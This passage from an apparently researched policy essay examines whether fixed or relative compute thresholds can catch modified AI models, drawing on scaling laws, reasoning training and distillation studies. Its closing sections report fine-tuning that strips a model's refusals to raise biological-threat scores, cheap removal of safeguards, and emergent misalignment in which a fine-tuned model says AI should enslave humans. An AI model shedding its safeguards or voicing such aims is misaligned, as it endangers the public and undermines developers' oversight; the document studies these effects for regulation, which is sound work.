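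It is hard to tell how many other companies make modifications of this size, because they rarely publish the split. Older fine-tunes were much smaller. In all three families of fine-tuned models that Pistillo and Villalobos compare (Bloomz, Flan and Minerva), fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute. Cursor may soon stop being a modifier, because it is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It would then face the ordinary rules for original developers.

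### Requiring either threshold or both

Lawmakers could use a fixed and a relative threshold together. The effective cutoff is then the lower of A and f × B if passing either one triggers duties, and the higher if a modifier has to pass both. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% proposal instead combines a relative threshold with a cumulative one. The last column of the table below applies their proposal with Europe's 10^25 FLOP threshold in place of the US executive order's 10^26.

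| Modification | Over one third or 3 × 10^25 | Over one third and 3 × 10^25 | Over one third and 3.3 × 10^24 | Over 15%, with total over 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 on a base of 10^23 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10^26 on a base of 5 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 10^22 on a base of 10^25 | No | No | No | No |
| 10^25 on a base of 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Composer 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

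If meeting either threshold is enough, the rule now catches the $112 million run, but it still catches the $56,000 run too. Lowering the absolute threshold to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't change which modifiers this rule catches. Requiring both thresholds protects small modifiers but still exempts the $112 million run. With an absolute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, requiring both catches nothing in the table, not even Composer 2.

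Pistillo and Villalobos' combination does better because it catches the three large modifications and exempts the two cheap ones. But the 15% condition still exempts some very large runs. If the base model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a modifier could use 7 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $79 million, without taking on any duties.

A relative threshold with a floor and a ceiling would avoid that. Duties might begin at a third of base compute, but never below 10^24 FLOP and never above 3 × 10^25:

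cutoff = the smaller of 3 × 10^25 and the larger of 10^24 and B / 3

This rule also catches the three large modifications and exempts the two cheap ones. A modifier could spend at most about $34 million without having duties, and nobody who spends less than about $1.1 million would have any. The rule also makes unpublished base compute less of a problem, because modifiers only need to find out how much compute trained the base model if they use between 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Those who use less are always exempt, and those who use more always have duties.

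A fixed cutoff of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives the same five answers with one number instead of three. The two rules differ on less extreme cases. If someone adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a base of 10^24, tripling its total compute, only the rule with a floor and a ceiling imposes duties. If someone adds 10^25 FLOP to a base of 6 × 10^25, only the fixed cutoff does. The more complicated rule is worth having if the first modification deserves more attention than the second, and that depends on how much capability each one adds.

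### The US export rule

One US regulation combined a fixed amount with a percentage. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover open-weight models. According to Perkins Coie, it applied to a closed model derived from an open one if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, "whichever is higher". The additional training therefore had to exceed both figures for the rule to apply.

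*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, gives different figures, 10^25 operations or 10%, and cites another law firm, WilmerHale. In both accounts, the higher of the two thresholds applied.

In both versions, the fixed amount is the stated percentage of 10^26 operations, which makes it nearly redundant. If "total" means all the training behind the finished model, any model large enough for the rule to cover had used more than 10^26 operations, so the percentage always gave the higher figure. A quarter of the finished model's total is also the same threshold as a third of base compute, because M > (B + M) / 4 simplifies to M > B / 3, where B is the base compute and M is the compute used to modify the model. If Perkins Coie's figures are right, the US rule and the European guidelines drew the line in the same place for these models.

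The conflict over the percentage matters for the $112 million run, assuming that its base model was open and the modifier kept the result closed. The finished model would total 6 × 10^26 operations, about 17% of them from the modifier, so it would be exempt if the threshold is 25% and controlled if it is 10%. Every other modified model in the tables, including Composer 2, totals less than 10^26 operations and would need no licence.

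Requiring both tests made more sense for export control than it would for safety duties. The government wanted to keep powerful weights from adversaries, and there was little point in guarding a slightly altered copy of a model that anyone could download. A safety regulator wants to prevent harm, which a modified model can cause whether or not its base model is public.

The same regulation also contained a purely relative limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) let approved data-centre operators import advanced chips on certain conditions. Outside the United States and a list of its partners, these operators could not train a controlled model without permission, but they could fine-tune one using up to 25% of the original model's training operations. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, that allowed up to 1.25 × 10^26, more than enough for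 the $112 million run.

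## How much general improvement extra training buys

Proposals for a relative threshold have ranged from 10% to a third of base compute, mostly without a supporting calculation. Pistillo and Villalobos, however, derived the 15% they proposed for the 2023 US executive order from a published scaling law, so it is possible to check whether that much extra training makes a model noticeably better.

### Where the 15% comes from

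Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of further training that produces a detectable general improvement. They wanted to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning, which they think rarely gives a model new general abilities, from "disguised model retraining".

They measure improvement by test loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and test loss is the average of this over text outside the training data. A model with a loss of 1.937 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. A 2% fall in loss reduces the number of tokens to 6.7.

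The scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fitted formulas to the results, and used them to design a model called Chinchilla. Pistillo and Villalobos reason from this work in four steps:

1. The standard deviation of the loss in the Chinchilla data is around 1%.
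2. To be 95% certain that a model has improved, one therefore needs a fall of about 2%.
3. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15.
4. Compute must then grow by a factor of 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4%.

They round this up to 15% to avoid false positives.

Fine-tuning would have counted towards the executive order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if it used more than 15% of the base model's compute, whether in one run or several. For example, adding 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to a base model of 9 × 10^25 brings the total above 10^26, but a regulator would ignore the addition because it is only 13% of base compute. Adding 1.5 × 10^25, or 17%, would make the model subject to the order. For a base model of 5 × 10^25, the 15% test makes no difference, because the modifier has to double the compute to reach 10^26. The test affects the outcome only if base compute is at least 87%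 of the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos give a different example, in which the rule covers models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a model would reach the threshold only after another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, almost six times its base compute. They seem to have taken 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the base model's compute. Their conclusion that only large organisations would be affected still holds, because the smallest fine-tune the rule could cover is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs around $13 million at the price they assume.

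### The part of the loss that training can't remove

The third step of the derivation is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues model loss as a sum of three terms:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text.

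The exponent of 0.15 follows from the other two, since 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15. It describes how the second and third terms shrink together when a developer increases model size and data in the best proportion. It doesn't apply to the floor or to a modifier, who normally keeps the number of parameters fixed.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937. The floor of 1.69 makes up 87% of that, so cutting the remaining 13% by 2% lowers the total by only about 0.25%.

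With the parameters fixed, compute is proportional to tokens, and only the third term changes. The table shows how much total loss falls as a result. Its last column uses corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Besiroglu's team reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The original team had rounded its constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early.

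| Further training of Chinchilla | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 15% more tokens | 0.32% lower loss | 0.19% lower loss |
| One third more tokens | 0.65% lower loss | 0.38% lower loss |
| Twice as many tokens | 1.5% lower loss | 0.85% lower loss |
| Tokens needed for a 2% fall | 2.6 times the original | 7.7 times the original |

Pistillo and Villalobos's own standard of a 2% fall would put the threshold for this model at about 160% of base compute under the published formula and well over 600% under the corrected one. The second figure is very rough, because the constant in the corrected data term has a standard error more than half its size. Both formulas also extrapolate, since the runs behind them used at most 500 billion tokens, but no plausible adjustment would lower the threshold to 15%.

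Almost all of the error comes from the loss floor, and holding the parameters fixed matters little. Under the published formula, 15% more tokens reduces the part of the loss above the floor by 2.5%, slightly more than Pistillo and Villalobos expected.

The 2% standard is doubtful because a spread of 1% across hundreds of different models doesn't show how precisely testers can compare one model before and after a modification on the same text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compares two versions of a model with about a billion parameters, one of which had several experiments built into its training. Their final losses were 2.6088 and 2.6100, a difference of 0.05%. One pair is weak evidence, but it suggests that testers can measure differences well below 1%.

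A more precise test would detect a smaller fall, which would lower the legal threshold even though the modifications had not changed. "Detectable" is therefore a poor substitute for "large enough to matter". Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds for the more modest purpose of identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, instead of tracking a particular level of capability over time.

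### Whether equal fractions buy equal improvements

The formula is more useful for comparing fixed and relative thresholds. The next table applies the published version to three base models and two modifications, one set as a fraction of base compute and the other as a fixed number of FLOP. All further training uses the same kind of data as before.

| Base model | Fall in loss from one third more compute | Fall in loss from 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
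|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.33% | 0.40% |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 0.36% | 0.01% |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.65% | 0.92% |

If a small and a large base model were trained on the same number of tokens, a third more compute improves both about equally, while the fixed amount improves the small model about forty times as much. This supports the European Commission's argument that a relative threshold treats models of different sizes alike, at least for a modifier who simply trains for longer.

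The loss curve does not support one third as the fraction. Each extra token lowers the loss a little less than the one before, and the curve has no bend at 15%, 33% or anywhere else. Extra training with the same fraction of base compute improves Chinchilla about twice as much as the two models with longer training. Developers now routinely train small models far longer than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, so a fixed fraction of base compute tends to produce less general improvement than it once did.

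### From loss to test scores

A model with a loss a few percent lower can be substantially more capable. Chinchilla and an earlier model, Gopher, took about the same compute to train, but Gopher had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text. The published formula puts Chinchilla's loss 2.8% below Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning and language tasks, they scored 65.1% and 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed some training details, which may account for part of the gap.

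So the 2% standard isn't trivial, and a model that met it would probably seem better to its users. The falls in the first table's top two rows are much smaller, at 0.2% to 0.7%. MMLU scores track loss only loosely, but if they moved in proportion to it, a third more training would have raised Chinchilla's score by less than two points.

Recent training records show similarly slow gains from more general text. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports test scores for 54 versions of a mathematics and search model, saved during general pre-training on about 4.2 trillion tokens. The last 1.7 trillion tokens increased the total by roughly two thirds and added 2.6 points on MMLU, 2.0 on school mathematics problems and 2.8 on a test of common sense. Under the one-third rule, an outside company that did this last part of the training would have been a provider.

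The baseline model in *Train Once, Answer All* was trained on 210 billion tokens and reached 94% of the benchmark performance of a published model of the same design with 19 times as much training. Models can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing, so the real gap in ability is probably wider than 6%. Even so, the improvement is small for an additional 18 times the baseline's compute. Larger models would need more training before returns fell this low.

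### Better-chosen data

Few modifiers would pay to train a model on more of the same text. They choose data for a purpose, and the Chinchilla formula is a poor guide to how much training on such data improves a model.

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia report the clearest measurements in *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024). They started from a model with 15 billion parameters, already trained on 8 trillion tokens. Most of their further training reused the original sources, with more weight on high-quality text and on subjects where the model was weak. The only new material was 2.8 billion tokens of questions and answers. They then averaged the model's scores on four tests of academic knowledge, common sense, mathematics in three languages and programming.

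| Added tokens | Share of base compute | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48.9 | 59.3 |
| 100 billion | 1.25% | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 300 billion | 3.75% | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| 1 trillion | 12.5% | 56.8 | 65.3 |

More than three quarters of the total gain came from the first 1.25%. The largest of the three runs reaches only the lowest fraction proposed for modifiers, 10%, so a 15% or one-third rule would cover none of them.

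Parmar and colleagues also trained the model on another 300 billion tokens in the original proportions, which raised its average to 51.5. With better-chosen data and the same training schedule, the average reached 55.4, so changing the data added more than the extra compute did. Even the rise to 51.5 is surprisingly large, because under the published Chinchilla formula, 3.75% more tokens should lower the loss by only about 0.05%. The rise is probably due in part to the researchers gradually reducing the size of the weight adjustments during the run, which tends to improve a model at the end of training.

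Some of these gains may not be new abilities. Parmar and colleagues say that question-and-answer data helps a model use knowledge it already has, and it may also teach the model the format of the tests. This distinction matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because users benefit from any ability a model can apply, whenever the model acquired it.

Original developers do much the same in mid-training, a late stage that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. *How2Everything* (2026) tracks how OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scores on a test of writing practical instructions. Doubling its pre-training from 371,000 to 743,000 steps raised the score only from 7.7 to 8.8. The score reached 10.4 by the end of pre-training, and mid-training then more than doubled it to 22.3.

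Mid-training can be very short. For the next generation of the same family, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens. Pre-training had used 5.93 trillion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), so mid-training added less than 2%. The same paper reports that the developers of SmolLM3, another small open model, used 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in the later ones, an extra 40%. If outside companies had done the later training on both models, only the company that modified SmolLM3 would have crossed the one-third threshold.

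Mid-training can raise a model's average score a lot while making it worse at some tasks. In *ArchSpace* (2026), it raised one baseline model's average from 27.9 to 46.3 and another's from 26.2 to 40.5, but both got worse at three of the tests, including one of common sense and one of trivia.

Changing the training task can also have a large effect. Pistillo and Villalobos mention UL2R, a method that continues training with a mixture of objectives. The researchers they cite say it can drastically improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute.

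### Moving into a new field

When the new data come from one field, such as computer code, Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, have come closest to the experiment that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed. In more than 450 runs on models of up to a billion parameters, they varied the original training and the further training separately. They measured loss on the new material, though, and not a profile of abilities. For a model of a given size, their formula is

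L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of original tokens, D₂ is the number of added tokens, E is a floor, and the other letters are positive constants. More original training gives the modifier a better starting point but makes each doubling of the added tokens less effective, an effect Liew and Kato call saturation.

For a given base model, each doubling of the added tokens cuts the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. Going from 1% to 2% of the original tokens therefore gives the same proportional cut as going from 20% to 40%. The improvement depends on the number of added tokens, and the ratio of that number to the original has no special role. This weakens the case for a relative threshold. It doesn't support a fixed FLOP threshold either, because the same number of tokens takes more compute on a larger model.

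Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, studied training that helps models handle longer documents. Their formula adds separate terms for model size, original training tokens and further training tokens, which implies that a given amount of further training helps equally however long the original training was. When Liew and Kato tried an additive formula on their own data, its errors were more than twice as large. The two studies measured different skills, so both may be right, and the best predictor may depend on the purpose of the modification.

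*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports how much four base models gained from training on more recent information. The gain correlated only weakly with base compute (0.20). The paper proposes that the number of original training tokens per parameter predicts the gain better, since models with less training for their size had more room to learn. But this pattern holds only without Llama 3.1 8B, which gained the least, and three models are too few to confirm it.

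Specialised gains can also come very early in extra training. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) describes training models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on company filings to the US securities regulator. Their loss on such filings fell most in the first 200 million tokens and began to level off after about 250 million. For a base model trained on one trillion tokens, 250 million more would be 0.025% of base compute. However, a model that predicts filings better isn't necessarily better at anything else.

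Training on specialised data can save a lot of compute. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into 16 subject groups, trained one general model, and then trained a separate copy further on each group. At large budgets, a single general model would have needed up to 50 times as much data to match the loss of the specialised copies. The copies have an advantage in this comparison because together they have 16 times as many parameters, but each one is no larger than the general model and handles only its own subject.

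Seto and colleagues can predict the loss after both stages with an average error of 0.012 to 0.023. That is accurate enough to plan a training run but not to confirm a cutoff at 15%, where the published Chinchilla formula predicts an improvement of only 0.006.

Loss on relevant material can still help predict later performance. When Cursor continued pre-training a Qwen model for three different lengths of time and then gave each version identical reinforcement learning, the versions with lower loss on code later earned higher rewards on programming tasks. During the main run on Kimi K2.5, the model's loss on Cursor's own code fell by about the same amount with each doubling of training, so the curve showed no point where a regulator could say it had become a new model.

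## Small modifications with large effects

Training a model on more of the same general text improves it slowly, but training chosen for a specific purpose can achieve far more with far less compute. Absolute and relative thresholds both miss nearly all of these low-compute modifications. How serious that is depends on whether a modification gives the model new general ability, makes it more capable in one dangerous field, or changes how it behaves.

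### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for cheap improvements. Suppose someone trains a model with C FLOP and then improves it, for example by fine-tuning it to use a web browser. Let C′ be the training compute that a model of the same family would have needed to reach the same test score without the improvement. Then

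compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for cases in which a small improved model beat a larger ordinary one. One was Toolformer, a model with about 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and the fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% as much. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

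| Improvement | Fine-tuning compute as a share of base | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | 0.01% | Over 13 on answering questions |
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | 0.1% | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | 0.3% | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
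| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | 10% | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics |

Most of the improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of base compute. Only the improvement in the last row reaches 10%, the lowest relative threshold proposed for modifiers.

The figures are rougher than they look. The definition assumes efficiently trained models, but GPT-3 was trained on far too little text for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute, which would cut Toolformer's gain to about 7. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 mostly reflects how badly models of any size follow instructions before they are trained to. Davidson and colleagues also warn that a gain on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as more pre-training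 would.

### Training models to reason

The most striking gains from little compute since then have come from training models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents the best-known case. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It then applied reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, up from 15.6%. DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but anyone can download the base model, so an outside company could have done the same training.

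For most of 2025, outsiders didn't know how much compute DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took. The estimate of about 20% that Erben and colleagues cite seems to come from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which put it at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, that the model generated 65,536 answers per training step. Guo and colleagues have since reported that it generated 512.

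They also report that the training occupied 512 H800 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of pre-training compute. But that figure is a ratio of chip-hours, and chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning because much of the time goes into generating answers. If they run at 5% to 20% of peak speed, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes, the training took 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.5% to 2% of base compute. An estimate based on the number of answers is lower still. At an average of perhaps 8,000 tokens each, the 5.3 million answers would have taken about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

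*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used far less compute. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning and answers that a Google model had generated. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. That is about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP at the speed the European Commission assumes, and it would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. If the base model was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens, as the larger Qwen2.5 models were, its pre-training used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 280,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

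The fine-tuned model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% on the AIME, up from 26.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the number of correct answers rose from 8 to 15. The model solved 17 when software made it reason for longer. Fine-tuning alone also raised its score from 84.0% to 92.6% on a set of 500 competition problems and from 49.0% to 56.6% on difficult science questions.

The choice of examples mattered much more than the amount of compute. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples brought little improvement over training on the 1,000 selected ones, although it would take roughly 59 times the compute for the same number of passes. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random or by a single criterion, AIME scores were around 30% lower on average.

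DeepSeek also distilled R1, the successor to R1-Zero, into smaller open models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 samples. One of these, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, then scored 72.6% on the AIME. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the model beat OpenAI's o1-mini at mathematics and programming, and that distillation worked better than running the same reinforcement learning on the small model. If the samples averaged 8,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the fine-tuning took about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

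All compute figures in the table below are estimates. The distilled model's starting score is that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is closely related to the distilled model's base model.

| Modified model | Base compute (FLOP) | Modification compute (FLOP) | Share of base | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 | 0.5% to 2% | 15.6% | 77.9% |
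| Qwen distilled from R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 0.07% | 26.7% | 72.6% |
| s1-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.0004% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

None of these modifications used close to a third of the base model's compute, or even 10%. All are far below SB 1047's fixed cutoff of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the higher of the AI Office's two fixed cutoffs, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and none brings the model's total compute to 10^25 FLOP. R1-Zero's training used several times the AI Office's lower cutoff of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which has since been abandoned, and the distilled model fell just below it. A cutoff low enough to cover s1-32B would be about $14 of computing, and it would also cover a great many ordinary fine-tunes.

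The distilled model also benefited from the teacher's training, which the modifier's total doesn't include. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses another model. Even multiplied by ten, the distilled model's modification compute would be only 0.7% of base compute.

### How gains grow with more reinforcement learning

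Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise as reinforcement learning continues. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score after C units of compute, R₀ the starting score, and A the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, a model makes 20% of its eventual gain by half of C_mid, 80% by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid.

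So this curve, unlike the loss curve for general text, has a stretch where improvement is fastest. That stretch is hard to use as a threshold because C_mid is not a fixed fraction of base compute. Letting the model write longer answers raised both C_mid and the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two modifiers could therefore use the same amount of compute on the same base model and get quite different results.

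The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. If that model was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens and the chips ran at 5% to 20% of peak speed, the run used very roughly 6% to 25% of base compute. Even this unusually long run would probably not have crossed the one-third cutoff.

Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, surpassed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A relative threshold allows more compute for larger base models, but here the larger model also got more from each FLOP, so the threshold would be most lenient where training is most effective. However, this is only one pair of models, and Scout may already have been ahead before the training began.

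The returns from reinforcement learning look poor at very large scale. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* draws on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model reason a hundred times longer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

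By Ord's figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points. If the same slope held for a modifier, increasing its compute from 1% to a third of the base model's would add about 23 points. The modifier could make this substantial gain without becoming a provider under the European guidelines.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) treats Ord's 10,000-fold figure with caution. The figure rests on a few points from OpenAI charts that have no numbers on the compute axis, and reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since those charts were made. Performance rises with compute more than twice as steeply under the best method that Khatri and colleagues tested as under the one DeepSeek used. If methods keep improving, a modifier will be able to do more below any given threshold, absolute or relative.

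Leading laboratories now put much more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, but they rarely publish the amount. Ord suggests that for the first reasoning models it took something like 1% as much compute as pre-training. Hacker and Holweg cite a far higher estimate for OpenAI's o1, so the early figures are very uncertain. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had taken about as much compute as pre-training. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from that ratio.

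DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen2.5 had received little training in long reasoning, which partly explains why a small amount helped them so much. As developers do more of this training before release, modifiers may have fewer gains left to make with little compute. Cursor, which started from a more recent model, used several times the base model's training compute to make its Composer models.

### How general the gains are

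Better reasoning helps with more kinds of tasks than browser use does. The 1,000 examples used to fine-tune s1-32B were mostly about mathematics, yet its science scores also rose. R1 roughly matched o1 on many reasoning tests, and its total compute was about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

But Guo and colleagues say that R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, where they had done little reinforcement learning. The stages that separate R1-Zero from the finished R1 also made little difference on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the two models scored 30.3% and 30.1%. Those stages had much more effect on how R1 responds to users. On a test of following precise instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3%.

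A modifier can copy such gains with very little compute. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of examples of reasoning, some of which came from R1-Zero. The resulting intermediate version scored 59.0% on the AIME before any reinforcement learning of its own. Fine-tuning gave it most of the benefit of R1-Zero's training, which had taken 101,000 chip-hours.

### Ability in one dangerous field

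A better mathematics score is not dangerous in itself. The most direct public evidence on dangerous abilities comes from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, which it released as an open-weight model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous an outsider could make the model. They used reinforcement learning to train one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on compute but could not train such a model from scratch.

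That modification is far larger than the one that produced s1-32B. The original training took about 2.1 million H100-hours, or roughly 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the Commission's assumed speed. At $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 H100-hours, about 24% of the original total, and $1.4 million buys a third. Reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per hour, so an attacker with $1 million would stay below the one-third cutoff, but one with close to $10 million might exceed it.

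The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and became better at using a web browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than human experts. Some of the apparent gain in ability on such a test therefore comes only from the model no longer refusing. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where refusals were not the obstacle. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests and about the same as o3 on a set of outside tests.

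Training for cybersecurity improved results on professional-level hacking exercises by no more than the margin of error, and no version of the model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. The other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added at most four percentage points. Removing refusals could not help, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in earlier training.

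According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither modified version reached "High" capability. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

This is evidence against the idea that a modest modification can easily make any open model dangerous. OpenAI had an interest in this result, which supported its decision to release the model, but it used its most effective training methods and published the study's weaknesses. For example, the training dataset was fairly small, and more pre-training on biology might have helped further.

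The results also apply to one base model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High capability if progress continues. A small gain could then make a model dangerous. If the base model already had the dangerous ability, a modifier would only have to remove its refusals. In that case, the danger would depend mainly on the base model, and the modifier's FLOP count would be a poor measure of it.

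### Changed conduct

Changing a model's behavior can take even less compute than s1-32B took. Research that Williams and colleagues cite shows that people who modify a model can train away its safeguards with little compute, and sometimes do so unintentionally.

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to the training, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answers contained security flaws that the users had not requested and were not told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the modified model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

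Betley and colleagues saw a weaker form of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model whose base compute was probably about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the fine-tuning took at most about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly one eight-millionth of the base compute.

In a control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users said they needed it for a legitimate purpose such as a class on security. The wider misbehaviour did not appear. The two experiments used almost the same compute, so no compute threshold could separate them. Because the code was the same, a regulator who looked only at the answers in the training data could not distinguish them either.

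Someone who modifies a model can detect this kind of damage by asking the finished model questions outside the subject of the fine-tuning. A short list of such questions takes little compute to run, so a regulator could require the check even from people who fine-tune on a single chip. Passing it wouldn't prove that the model was safe, but the check would be more useful here than an exact FLOP count.

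### Whether fine-tuning adds ability or draws it out

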